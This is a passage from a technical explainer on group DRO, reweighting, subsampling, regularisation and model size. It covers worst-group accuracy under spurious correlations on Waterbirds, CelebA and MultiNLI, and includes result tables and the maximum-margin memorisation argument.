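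| **Group DRO** | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Ordinary training (ERM) leaves group B with the higher loss. Reweighting overcorrects because B's loss changes more steeply with θ, so the large group ends up with the higher loss instead. Group DRO stops where the two losses are equal, and in this example it does better than reweighting even on average.

Equalizing losses across groups can, however, make a model much less accurate on the majority. *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (Słowik and Bottou, 2021) gives an example in which a linear classifier trained by ERM is right on 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority, while one trained with group DRO is right on 83% and 82%. The minority gains 24 percentage points and the majority loses 14, which seems a reasonable trade if the groups matter equally.

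It is less reasonable if one group is hard for reasons that training cannot fix. Słowik and Bottou consider a group whose data come from bad cameras, so that its loss will always be high. Group DRO then optimises for that group alone, and may make all the others much worse for a small improvement. Their remedy is to subtract a constant $r_g$ from each group's loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{g}\,\big(L_g(\theta)-r_g\big).$$

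The constants determine which differences between groups are acceptable. One option is to set $r_g$ to the lowest loss that the same kind of model can reach when trained for that group alone. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) use this version, the excess loss, in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* for patients who have had different medical tests. Some combinations of tests carry less information about the outcome, so those patients' outcomes are harder for any model to predict.

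Suppose one group has a loss of 0.65 and could reach 0.60, while another has a loss of 0.50 and could reach 0.10. Ordinary group DRO would focus on the first group, which has little to gain, while the excess-loss version would focus on the second. The excess-loss version requires estimating the achievable losses, which is difficult for a group with few examples. Sagawa and colleagues also adjust the comparison between groups by adding a term to each group's loss that is larger for smaller groups.

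Another option is to limit the weight any group can have. Soma and colleagues suggest this for cases where a few outlier groups would otherwise dominate, which can happen when an algorithm generates the groups.

### When fixed weights give the same model

In the one-parameter example, fixed weights can also produce the group DRO solution. With a weight of 2/3 on group A and 1/3 on group B, the weighted loss is lowest at θ = 2/3. Sagawa and colleagues proved that such weights always exist if the loss is continuous and convex, and the set of allowed parameters and the uncertainty set are both convex, closed and bounded.

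The proof relies on a minimax theorem. Under these conditions, the final value is the same whether one picks the model or the mixture first. There is then a model θ* and a mixture Q* such that Q* is the worst mixture for θ* and θ* has the lowest possible loss under Q*. Training on data weighted to match Q* can therefore give the group DRO model. If several models tie for the lowest loss under Q*, some may do worse than θ* on the worst group.

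But the right weights are hard to know in advance. In the example they are neither the training shares (95% and 5%) nor equal, and deriving them required already knowing the answer, θ = 2/3. Sagawa and colleagues point out that finding them in general means solving another version of the DRO problem.

If the loss is not convex, there may be no fixed weights for which minimizing the weighted average loss gives the group DRO solution. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two equally common data points and one parameter. The group DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but any fixed weights lead to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

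| | Loss on point 1 | Loss on point 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Compromise** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Model B** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If point 1 has weight w and point 2 has weight 1 − w, the weighted loss is 1 − w for model A, w for model B and 0.6 for the compromise. Either w or 1 − w is at most 0.5, so weighted training always picks A or B. If the loss were convex and the compromise lay halfway between A and B, this could not happen, because the compromise's loss on each point would be at most 0.5, the average of 0 and 1.

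Słowik and Bottou proved a weaker result that does not need convexity. If the group losses are differentiable, then at any local minimum of the group DRO objective, the loss on some mixture of the groups has zero gradient. But that point need not be a minimum of the mixture's loss, and could even be a maximum.

They nevertheless doubt that this matters much in practice. An algorithm that repeatedly steps downhill on a weighted loss will move away from a maximum, so it would not find such a compromise. They also cite evidence that the loss surface of a large network is nearly flat in most directions and curves upwards in a few, which makes the problem unlikely to arise. They conclude that an efficient group DRO algorithm does not differ substantially from ERM on data with well-chosen weights.

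This is compatible with the counterexample, which shows that good weights don't always exist, but doesn't show that Waterbirds or CelebA lack them. Even when good weights exist, the training method still has to find them. Group DRO searches for them during training, while reweighting sets each group's weight to one over its share of the training data, on the assumption that this is close enough.

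### How the methods compared in experiments

Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM, upweighting and group DRO by fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on the two image datasets and BERT on MultiNLI. Upweighting here means sampling each group equally often. For each method, they tried the same penalties on large parameters and kept the network from the point in training when worst-group validation accuracy was highest. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

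| | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds** | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| **CelebA** | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| **MultiNLI** | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

On the image datasets, most of the improvement comes from simply giving the rare groups more weight. Upweighting raised worst-group accuracy by 24 points on Waterbirds and 36 on CelebA, and group DRO added another 3.4 and 5.6. If the two methods' errors are independent, these additional gains are only about 2 and 1.5 times the standard deviation expected from the small test groups. Group DRO also had the benefit of the adjustment for group size, which has no effect on a weighted average. The image results are therefore weak evidence that adapting the weights is itself better than keeping them fixed.

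The difference on MultiNLI is much larger than the noise, and group DRO used no group-size adjustment there. Upweighting did slightly worse than ERM, which Sagawa and colleagues attribute to overemphasizing the rare group at the expense of the others. The two smallest groups, entailment and neutral pairs with a negation word, together contain 1.7% of the training pairs, and upweighting gives them a third of the total weight.

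Idrissi and colleagues later repeated the comparison with more extensive tuning. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy was 67.6% with ERM, 69.6% with reweighting and 78.0% with group DRO. This confirmed the advantage of group DRO but not the earlier finding that upweighting does harm. The researchers suggest that balancing is too strong for a cue that appears in so few pairs, because it removes the correlation completely but makes poor use of the rest of the data. Group DRO can stop increasing a group's weight once its loss is no longer high.

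This explanation is plausible, but neither team tested it directly. It also fits Bell and colleagues' finding that negation words are not the main source of difficulty in MultiNLI. Group DRO can help a group that is hard for any reason, so its clearest advantage over fixed weights may have little to do with shortcuts.

The networks in this comparison could also be trained with a stronger penalty, early stopping or both. Without such limits, a large network's training loss is close to zero in every group. As Sagawa and colleagues point out in their slides, group DRO controls only the training error, so it then has little left to improve.

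## What happened when group-robust networks were regularised or shrunk?

A network that cannot fit all its training examples gets some of them wrong, and the training objective determines which groups those errors fall on. Researchers can limit how well a network fits by regularising a large one, with a stronger penalty on its parameters or a shorter training run, or by using a smaller one. Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with ERM on regularised large networks in their group DRO paper. In their later paper on overparameterisation, they varied the model's size and trained it with reweighting.

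### Holding back a large network

On Waterbirds, the researchers limited a pretrained ResNet-50 with either the strong penalty of λ = 1.0 or early stopping after one pass through the data. On CelebA, the strong penalty was λ = 0.1, and early stopping cut training from 50 passes to one. For BERT on MultiNLI, they used only early stopping, which cut training from 20 passes to three. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, with worst-group training accuracy in brackets.

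| | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds, standard** | 60.0% (100.0%) | 76.9% (100.0%) |
| **Waterbirds, strong penalty** | 21.3% (35.7%) | 84.6% (97.5%) |
| **Waterbirds, early stopping** | 6.7% (7.1%) | 86.0% (74.2%) |
| **CelebA, standard** | 41.1% (99.9%) | 41.1% (100.0%) |
| **CelebA, strong penalty** | 37.8% (40.4%) | 86.7% (93.4%) |
| **CelebA, early stopping** | 25.0% (14.2%) | 88.3% (85.1%) |
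| **MultiNLI, standard** | 65.7% (99.9%) | 66.4% (99.0%) |
| **MultiNLI, early stopping** | 66.0% (78.6%) | 77.7% (83.3%) |

Limiting effective capacity raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy on all three datasets, by 46 or 47 points on CelebA, 11 on MultiNLI, and 8 or 9 on Waterbirds. ERM did not benefit on any of them. Early stopping made almost no difference to it on MultiNLI. On the image datasets, both ways of limiting capacity lowered its worst-group accuracy, and early stopping lowered it by 53 points on Waterbirds.

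The training figures help to explain this. A network can do badly on a group in testing either because it already gets the group wrong in training or because what it learned does not carry over to new images. On CelebA with standard settings, the ERM network's worst-group accuracy was 99.9% in training and 41.1% in testing, a drop of 59 points. The strong penalty reduced the drop to less than 3 points, but only because the network stopped memorising the rare group and its training accuracy on that group fell to 40%. With group DRO, the same penalty reduced the drop to 7 points while training accuracy stayed at 93%, because the group DRO objective stays high if the loss on any group is high.

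Average accuracy did not reveal this. The penalised ERM network had the highest average accuracy in the comparison, 95.8% on the CelebA test set, but its worst-group accuracy was 37.8%. Anyone choosing the penalty by average accuracy would have picked this network. Group DRO averaged 93.5% with the strong penalty and 91.8% with early stopping.

After one pass through Waterbirds, the ERM network had an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%. A classifier that used only the background would score 95% on average and 0% on the worst group, so the network was probably relying almost entirely on the background. Landbirds also outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, which may have made the network even more likely to label a waterbird on land as a landbird. Longer training raised worst-group accuracy to 60%, so the network must have learned something general about birds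 while fitting the training images whose backgrounds didn't match the bird.

### Why a penalty can make ERM worse

One might expect a penalty on large parameters to make a model more cautious about every feature. In fact it can move weight from the core feature to the spurious one, even in a linear model. Suppose the label equals a core feature x, and a spurious feature z has correlation ρ with x. Both have mean 0 and variance 1. A linear model predicts ax + bz, and training minimises the expected squared error plus the penalty λ(a² + b²). The solution is

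$$a=\frac{1+\lambda-\rho^2}{(1+\lambda)^2-\rho^2},\qquad b=\frac{\lambda\rho}{(1+\lambda)^2-\rho^2}.$$

Without a penalty, a = 1 and b = 0, so the model ignores the spurious feature. With ρ = 0.9, the weights change as follows:

| λ | Weight on core feature | Weight on spurious feature | Ratio of spurious to core |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **0.1** | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| **1** | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.76 |

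The penalty depends on the squares of the weights, so two moderate weights are penalised less than one large one. When the features are strongly correlated, splitting the weight between them raises the average error only slightly, but it greatly raises the error on examples where the two features disagree.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analysed this effect for linear regression with many features. They measured reliance on the spurious feature by replacing each example's core feature with an unrelated one and calculating how much the model's output still varied with the original label. Without a penalty, and with enough data, the expected reliance was zero. They also proved that, at the penalty strength λ that gives the lowest ordinary test loss, reliance on the spurious feature is still increasing with λ. Tuning the penalty for average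 performance therefore produces a model that uses the shortcut to some extent.

This agrees with the direction of the ERM results on Waterbirds and CelebA, but it's unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the linear model can recover the core rule exactly given enough data, while an unpenalised ResNet-50 trained by ERM already does badly on the minority groups.

### Doubts about the comparison

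The main claim of the group DRO paper is that group DRO does no better than ERM when the network fits its training data perfectly. That is true of the CelebA and MultiNLI results but not of Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy was 76.9% with group DRO and 60.0% with ERM. The test set has 642 waterbirds on land, so the standard deviation of each figure is at most about 2 points, and chance in the test sample does not explain a 17-point gap. Differences between training runs could account for some of it. The rest must come from the group weights changing how the network fitted the data, even though both networks reached 100% training accuracy in every group.

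In theory, how the training examples are weighted should hardly matter in this situation. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that very wide networks trained with reweighting or group DRO make nearly the same predictions as unregularised ERM if the penalty is too weak to noticeably lower training performance. The Waterbirds result suggests that a pretrained ResNet-50 may not behave like the networks in the theorem.

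The strong-penalty runs also differed from the standard ones in learning rate. The penalty interacts with batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside the network, so Sagawa and colleagues had to choose a new learning rate for each value of λ. The rate for the strong penalty was 100 times lower on Waterbirds and 10 times lower on CelebA. Some of the change between the standard and strong-penalty rows may therefore come from slower learning. The comparison between ERM and group DRO within a row does not have this problem, because both methods used the same learning rate.

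Sagawa and colleagues found that only early stopping improved BERT's worst-group accuracy. They also tried seven penalty strengths, from 0.01 to 10, but worst-group accuracy was similar to or worse than with no penalty. The early-stopped run lasted three passes, which is the length BERT's developers had suggested for fine-tuning, so the 20-pass run was the unusual one. On MultiNLI, group DRO beat ERM when BERT trained for the usual length of time.

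Evidence from newer language models is mixed. *STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four Llama models of 1 to 70 billion parameters to label messages between patients and clinicians, with nine types of communication as the groups. Standard group DRO lowered the scores of the three smaller models by an average of nearly 2 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The paper's own version, which gives extra weight only to groups that stay difficult, improved all four models. Stronger regularisation helped that version in all nine groups and narrowed the range of their validation losses from 0.12 to 0.08. This supports combining group DRO with regularisation, but it provides little evidence about shortcuts, because the groups were types of label and involved no spurious attribute.

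The most serious doubt is about the size of group DRO's advantage over ERM. Idrissi and colleagues tuned more extensively, varying learning rates, penalties, batch sizes and stopping points. ERM then reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 87.1% and 86.9% for group DRO. These gaps of 1.6 and 7.2 points are far smaller than the gaps of 63 and 49 points in the strong-penalty rows of the table.

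So ERM does not always do badly on the worst group when training is limited. The strong penalties and single-pass runs suited group DRO, and ERM can do much better with other settings. The results from Idrissi and colleagues show that much of ERM's disadvantage in the original experiments depended on the choice of settings, but not which setting made the difference, because several were varied together. Idrissi and colleagues needed validation data with group labels to choose their settings.

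### Adjusting for group size

Even with regularisation, accuracy fell more from training to test in some groups than in others. For the penalised group DRO network on Waterbirds, it fell by 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest. Since the smallest group's test accuracy was 84.6%, its training accuracy must have been 100%. The network was still correctly classifying all 56 waterbirds on land in the training set, which left little for ordinary group DRO to improve, because it compares groups by training loss.

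Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an estimate of the expected drop to each group's loss. If $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group g, the adjusted objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{g}\left(L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right).$$

The constant C stands for the model's capacity, and the researchers chose it by trying whole numbers from 0 to 5. The square root comes from statistical learning theory, where common upper bounds on the gap between training and test loss shrink in proportion to 1/√n. It's a rule of thumb here, since nothing guarantees that a deep network's gap has this form. On Waterbirds the best value was C = 2, which gives the following terms:

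| | Training images | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds on land** | 56 | 0.267 |
| **Landbirds on water** | 184 | 0.147 |
| **Waterbirds on water** | 1,057 | 0.062 |
| **Landbirds on land** | 3,498 | 0.034 |

With these terms, a training loss of 0.10 on waterbirds on land counts as much as a loss of 0.33 on landbirds on land. Training therefore continues to prioritise the smallest group well after its loss has fallen below the others'. The adjustment does not affect ERM or reweighting, because it only adds a constant to their total loss.

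On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. At C = 4 it overcorrected, so the small groups did better and the large ones did worse. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. That is two more blond men classified correctly out of 180, which could easily be chance. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the penalty had already made the drops more even on CelebA, so the adjustment had less to correct.

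Choosing C was also easier on Waterbirds than it would usually be, because the researchers had balanced the backgrounds in the validation set. They note that tuning on a set as skewed as the training data would probably be noisier.

Group DRO was less sensitive to the exact definition of the groups. In another experiment on CelebA, the researchers replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling. The five yes-or-no attributes and two hair colours made 64 groups. With the strong penalty, group DRO's accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, which was 8 points lower than with the correct groups but 41 points higher than ERM's with the same penalty.

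### Shrinking the network

The networks discussed so far were all large. In the overparameterisation paper, Sagawa and colleagues asked whether using fewer parameters would have a similar effect to regularisation under reweighting. For CelebA, they varied the width of a ten-layer ResNet with the standard weak penalty. Worst-group accuracy fluctuated a lot from one pass to the next, so they averaged it over the last ten of 50 passes.

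For Waterbirds, they varied the number of random features. A pretrained ResNet-18, which they left unchanged, turned each photograph into a list of numbers. They multiplied that list by a random matrix and set negative results to zero to get the features. They trained only a logistic regression on these features, with no penalty, so adding features made the model larger without changing the information it received.

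| | Worst-group training accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **CelebA, width 1** | 87.6% | 74.4% |
| **CelebA, wide enough to fit all the data** | 100% | Below 40% |
| **Waterbirds, 90 random features** | 82.3% | 73.4% |
| **Waterbirds, enough features to fit all the data** | 100% | 57.6% at best |

On both datasets, the smaller model did much better on the worst group. The difference on CelebA was more than 30 points, far too large to be sampling noise from the small test group. The large models had their lowest test accuracy on the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, although they had classified every training example in those groups correctly.

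Average accuracy, unlike worst-group accuracy, kept improving with size. The width-1 network classified 88.7% of the CelebA test set correctly, not much better than the roughly 85% it would have scored by labelling nobody blond. Its worst-group accuracy is therefore good only compared with that of the wider networks. In the group DRO paper, a ResNet-50 with upweighting and tuned regularisation scored 9 points higher than the width-1 network on the worst group and 4 points higher on average. The comparison is imperfect because ResNet-50 is a different architecture and started from pretrained weights, but it gives no reason to prefer a very small network to a large regularised one.

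The best Waterbirds model had 90 features, although the researchers had tried models with as few as one. They note that models with very few random features do badly on their simulated data because these models cannot represent a good rule. Reducing capacity helps until the core feature becomes too hard to use.

The result is specific to reweighting. With ERM, the same models did badly on the worst group at every size, and with subsampling, larger models did better. Pham, Chan and colleagues also found no harm from size under ERM in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021).

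Large networks can also do badly on the worst group even when they have learned the core feature. Menon, Rawat and Kumar, in *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation*, trained networks by ERM, froze all but the final classification layer, and retrained that layer on data with the larger groups subsampled. With corrections of this kind, larger networks could do better on the worst group. In those cases, the earlier layers had represented enough about the core feature, and the fault lay mainly in how the final layer used it.

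### Simulating the effect of size

Real datasets differ in too many ways to show which property makes larger models worse. Sagawa and colleagues therefore generated 3,000 training examples in which they could control the groups directly. Each example has a label y and a spurious attribute a, both either 1 or −1. In the majority groups a = y, and in the minority groups a = −y. The input consists of 100 core values, which scatter around y, and 100 spurious values, which scatter around a:

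$$x_{\text{core}}\mid y\sim\mathcal{N}(y\mathbf{1},\,\sigma^2_{\text{core}}I),\qquad x_{\text{spu}}\mid a\sim\mathcal{N}(a\mathbf{1},\,\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}I).$$

The researchers varied two properties of these data. One was the majority share, the fraction of examples in which the shortcut gives the right answer. The other was the ratio

$$r=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{core}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}},$$

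which measures how informative the spurious values are about a, relative to how informative the core values are about y. The default settings favoured the shortcut, with a majority share of 90%, a core variance of 100 and a spurious variance of 1, so that r = 100.

Averaging the 100 core values reduces their variance from 100 to 1. The average then has the same sign as the label about 84% of the time, the best any rule based only on the core values can do. The average of the spurious values has a standard deviation of 0.1, so it gives the value of a almost without error. A rule based on it is right on 90% of the training examples and wrong on every minority example.

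The models were again logistic regressions on random features, trained with the reweighted loss, and the results resembled those on the real datasets. A model too small to fit all the data had the best worst-group accuracy, 71.5%, while very large models levelled off at about 45%. The large models did very well on the majority groups and badly on the minority groups. Since the groups differ only in whether a matches y, these models must have been using the spurious values. With those values replaced by noise that carried no information about a, a large model had the best worst-group accuracy.

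Larger models also did better when the groups were balanced, and when the spurious values were uninformative enough. Small models did better only at ratios of about 1 or more. A larger majority share lowered worst-group accuracy for both small and large models, while more informative spurious values hurt large models and hardly affected small ones.

Sagawa and colleagues explain the pattern by how many examples a model would have to memorise. A model that fits all the data must memorise every example that its general rule gets wrong, and they propose that training favours the rule that leaves the fewest. The expected numbers follow from the settings of the simulation:

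| Majority share | Ratio r | Exceptions to the shortcut | Exceptions to the core rule | Which models did better on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 100 | 300 | 476 | Smaller |
| **50%** | 100 | 1,500 | 476 | Larger |
| **90%** | 1 | 681 | 476 | Near the turning point |

With the default settings, the shortcut leaves fewer exceptions, so a large model can use it and memorise the minority. Balancing the groups makes the shortcut useless as a general rule and leaves 1,500 exceptions. In the last row, the spurious values are as noisy as the core values, which produces exceptions in the majority groups too. By this count, the two rules would tie at a ratio of about 2, reasonably close to the ratio of 1 at which small models began to do better. The count is approximate because a real model can combine both kinds of value.

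The explanation fits Waterbirds fairly well, since the shortcut leaves only 240 exceptions there.

The simulation fits CelebA much less well. In the simulation's terms, the CelebA majority is blond women and non-blond men, who make up only 55% of the training set. That is close to the balanced case, in which larger models did better, yet on CelebA they did much worse. This is probably because the simulated shortcut works equally well for both labels, while the useful shortcut on CelebA applies only to men. Blond men are less than 1% of the data, so a model can easily memorise them whatever the overall majority share. The simulation therefore shows one way that size can do harm, but its two properties do not predict what will happen on every dataset.

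Sagawa and colleagues note that the simulation also simplifies the problem by making the shortcut and the core feature equally easy to learn. The model relies on the shortcut there because it is less noisy. In real images, simplicity bias could also favour the shortcut, and the number of exceptions would not capture that.

### Size and penalty together

The same researchers also varied model size and penalty strength together, which helps separate the effect of the number of parameters from the effect of how closely the model fits the training data. They first took the largest random-feature models, with 10,000 features, and raised the penalty strength, λ, from one billionth to 100. With reweighting, worst-group accuracy on both Waterbirds and the simulated data was highest when the penalty was strong enough to prevent a perfect fit. Average accuracy was highest with almost no penalty. ERM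 did badly on the worst group at every penalty strength.

The penalty made little difference to small models, which could not fit all the data even without it. For large models, it reduced and sometimes reversed the harm from size. At λ = 0.1, larger models had better worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but small models still had the best on CelebA and the simulated data. At λ = 10, larger models also did better on the simulated data.

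For these random-feature models, then, having many parameters hurt mainly when the penalty was weak enough to let the model fit the minority examples exactly. It's less clear whether this holds for the CelebA networks, because Sagawa and colleagues did not try the full range of penalties on them. Each value would have needed its own learning rate, which would have taken too much computation. At the one strong penalty they tried, the worst-group accuracy of the wide networks improved a great deal, but a narrow network still did best.

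## Why can a large network cancel the effect of the weights?

A large model that fits all its training examples can end up making much the same predictions whether or not training gave some examples extra weight. Byrd and Lipton (2019) showed this in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* with a network that told cats from dogs. They reweighted the two classes at 17 ratios, from 256:1 to 1:256, and at each ratio trained the network for 1,000 passes through 5,000 photographs of each animal.

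Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. The effect faded with further training, and for most ratios the result became indistinguishable from that of unweighted training. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of runs that had the same weights and differed only in their random seed. The first figure is slightly raised because each of the 17 models was a majority vote over nine runs, but changing the weights affected the labels no more than changing the seed did.

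The weights could have had little effect because a perfect classifier of cats and dogs makes no errors, so weights should not change it. Byrd and Lipton therefore repeated the experiment with 5% of the training labels flipped. No classifier could then predict every label in new data of this kind, but the network could still fit its training set, and the weights still had little effect. Their effect also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases.

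These experiments weighted classes rather than groups and had no spurious attribute. But as in reweighted training on Waterbirds, the model was large enough to fit every training example, so there were no training errors for the weights to shift from one kind of example to another.

### The maximum-margin separator

For a linear model, the fading follows from the shape of the loss. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and let the model predict the sign of θ·x. The logistic loss on an example is

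$$\ell=\log\big(1+e^{-y\,\theta\cdot x}\big).$$

We can write the parameter vector θ as cu, where c is its length and u is its direction. Only the direction affects which label the model predicts. The margin of example i, $m_i = y_i\,u\cdot x_i$, is its signed distance from the decision boundary, positive if the example is on the correct side.

Once every margin is positive, increasing c lowers the loss on every example, so training keeps increasing c and never reaches a minimum. For large c, the loss on an example is close to $e^{-cm_i}$, and the weighted total is

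$$\sum_i w_i\,e^{-c\,m_i}=\sum_i e^{-c\,\left(m_i-\frac{\ln w_i}{c}\right)}.$$

A weight of $w_i$ therefore has the same effect as reducing the example's margin by $\ln(w_i)/c$. A weight of 19 effectively reduces the margin by 0.59 when $c$ is 5, but by only 0.03 when $c$ is 100.

As c grows, the examples with the smallest margin increasingly dominate the total. The direction that minimises the loss then approaches the maximum-margin separator, whose smallest margin is as large as possible. The table compares two separators on one majority example with weight 1 and one minority example with weight 19.

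| | Majority margin | Minority margin | Weighted loss at c = 5 | Weighted loss at c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Separator A** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.000006 |
| **Separator B** | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.00012 |

At c = 5, the weight gives B the lower loss, because B keeps the minority example further from the boundary. Above about c = 15, A has the lower loss, because its smallest margin is larger. With a heavier weight, A would still overtake B, but at a larger c.

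Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that gradient descent on a linear model approaches the maximum-margin separator for any fixed positive weights, if some linear rule fits all the data. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) give a simple intuition for why the weights don't change this result in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies of a point do not change how far the nearest points are from the boundary.

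Xu and colleagues showed that if no linear rule fits all the data, the weights determine part of the solution however long training lasts. The small models for which reweighting worked were in this situation.

### Counting the exceptions

So far, the argument shows only that reweighting and ERM lead a large linear model to the same solution, not that this solution uses the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues hypothesise that training favours the rule that leaves the fewest exceptions to memorise, which would explain why the model uses the shortcut.

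In the earlier example of 1,000 bird images, the background suggests the wrong label in 50, and the shape rule is wrong on 10% of each kind. A large model can use either rule and memorise the exceptions.

| | Exceptions to the background rule | Exceptions to the shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| **All 1,000 images, with any weights** | 50 | 100 |
| **Subsample of 50 matching and 50 misleading images** | 50 | 10 |

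On the full data, the background rule leaves half as many images to memorise. Reweighting doesn't change this, because counting each misleading image 19 times is like adding 18 copies of it, and a model that has memorised the original doesn't need to memorise the copies separately. The model would get every training image right and still have a worst-group accuracy of about 0% on new images.

Subsampling removes 900 of the images whose background matches the label, including 90 exceptions to the shape rule. The shape rule then leaves far fewer images to memorise, and its worst-group accuracy is 90%. This works even if the groups aren't exactly equal. If k matching images remain, the shape rule has 0.1(k + 50) exceptions, which is below 50 when k is below 450.

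In general, a minority share of m gives the background rule mn exceptions among n images, and an error rate of e gives the core rule en. A model that fits everything and memorises as little as possible therefore uses the shortcut when

$$m<e.$$

Under the same condition, ERM favoured the shortcut in a model too small to memorise anything. Reweighting replaces m with one half for the small model, but only changing the data does that for the large one.

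There is some direct evidence that deep networks memorise minority examples in this way. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces the memorisation to a small portion of a network's neurons and links it to the gap between high training accuracy and poor test accuracy on minority groups.

### A linear model in which the shortcut provably prevails

Sagawa and colleagues turned the counting argument into a theorem. Their model is linear, and each example has one core feature, one spurious feature and N noise features:

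$$x_{\text{core}}\sim\mathcal{N}(y,\sigma^2_{\text{core}}),\qquad x_{\text{spu}}\sim\mathcal{N}(a,\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}),\qquad x_{\text{noise}}\sim\mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\tfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{N}I_N\right).$$

The noise features contain no information about the label, but they let the model memorise training examples. When N is large, the noise vectors of any two examples are almost at right angles, so adding α times one example's noise vector to the parameters changes that example's score by about $\alpha\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ and hardly affects any other example, including new ones.

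Memorising makes the parameter vector longer. Raising one example's score by δ adds about $\delta^2/\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ to its squared length. The added length matters because the maximum-margin separator is, up to scale, the shortest parameter vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

Suppose the spurious feature is almost noiseless and the model gives it a weight of 1. The majority examples then have scores of about 1, so the model doesn't need to memorise them. Each minority example has a score of about −1, and raising that score to 1 adds $4/\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ to the total. The total therefore grows only with the number of minority examples.

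A model that uses the core feature instead has exceptions in every group. If $\sigma^2_{\text{core}}=1$, the core feature has the wrong sign in about 16% of examples. A larger weight on it doesn't help, because it pushes those scores further in the wrong direction. The cost of memorising them grows with the size of the whole training set. In the paper's two bounds, which hold with high probability when N is large enough,

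$$\|w_{\text{use-spu}}\|^2\le\gamma_1^2+\frac{\gamma_2\,n_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}},\qquad \|w_{\text{use-core}}\|^2\ge\frac{\gamma_3\,n}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}.$$

Here $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples, $n$ is the total, and the $\gamma$s are positive constants. The first bound applies to at least one separator that ignores the core feature, and the second to every separator that ignores the spurious one. If the minority is a small enough share of the data, the separator based on the spurious feature is shorter. The full proof also covers separators that use both features.

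The theorem states that the worst-group accuracy of the maximum-margin separator is at most 1/3 for all sufficiently large N, if

- minority examples make up no more than 1 in 2,001 of the training set, and there are at least 100 of them,
- the core feature is noisy, with $\sigma^2_{\text{core}}\ge 1$,
- the spurious feature is very precise, with $\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}\le 1/(16\log 100\,n_{\text{maj}})$, where $n_{\text{maj}}$ is the number of majority examples, and
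- the noise features are not too large, with $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}\le n_{\text{maj}}/600^2$.

Without noise features, the model has only two parameters and cannot memorise. For this case, the theorem assumes a minority share of exactly 1 in 2,001, a core variance of 1 and a spurious variance of 0. Under these assumptions, reweighting gives a worst-group accuracy above 3/4 as the dataset grows. The large model's limit of 1/3 applies to both ERM and reweighting because both lead to the same separator.

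These conditions are far more extreme than those in the datasets, requiring more than 200,000 training examples and a minority share about a hundred times smaller than in Waterbirds. The theorem proves that size can cause this kind of harm under reweighting, but it doesn't predict how much harm to expect on real images. It also represents size by adding irrelevant inputs, whereas widening a real network leaves the input photograph unchanged. Sagawa and colleagues tested this substitution on simulated data and found that the linear model behaved much like their random-feature models when both were large, but not when both were very small.

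### Discarding images instead of weighting them

If the count of exceptions is what matters, subsampling should help a large model where reweighting fails. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on CelebA.

| | Share of the training data used | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small model, reweighting** | 100% | 88.7% | 74.4% |
| **Large model, subsampling** | 3.4% | 88.9% | 84.9% |

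The large model did 10.5 points better on the worst group. If both worst-group figures come from the 180 blond men in the test set, the gap is about 2.5 standard errors. The difference from large reweighted models is much clearer, since those scored below 40%.

On CelebA, Waterbirds and the simulated data, larger models trained on the subsample did better both on average and on the worst group. Changing the strength of the penalty on large parameters also had fairly little effect on subsampled models. This fits the explanation, because there is no need to prevent memorisation when the shortcut is of little use.

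Byrd and Lipton had seen the same contrast with classes. When they removed some of the cats or some of the dogs from the training set, the network labelled more test images as the larger class. Weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance.

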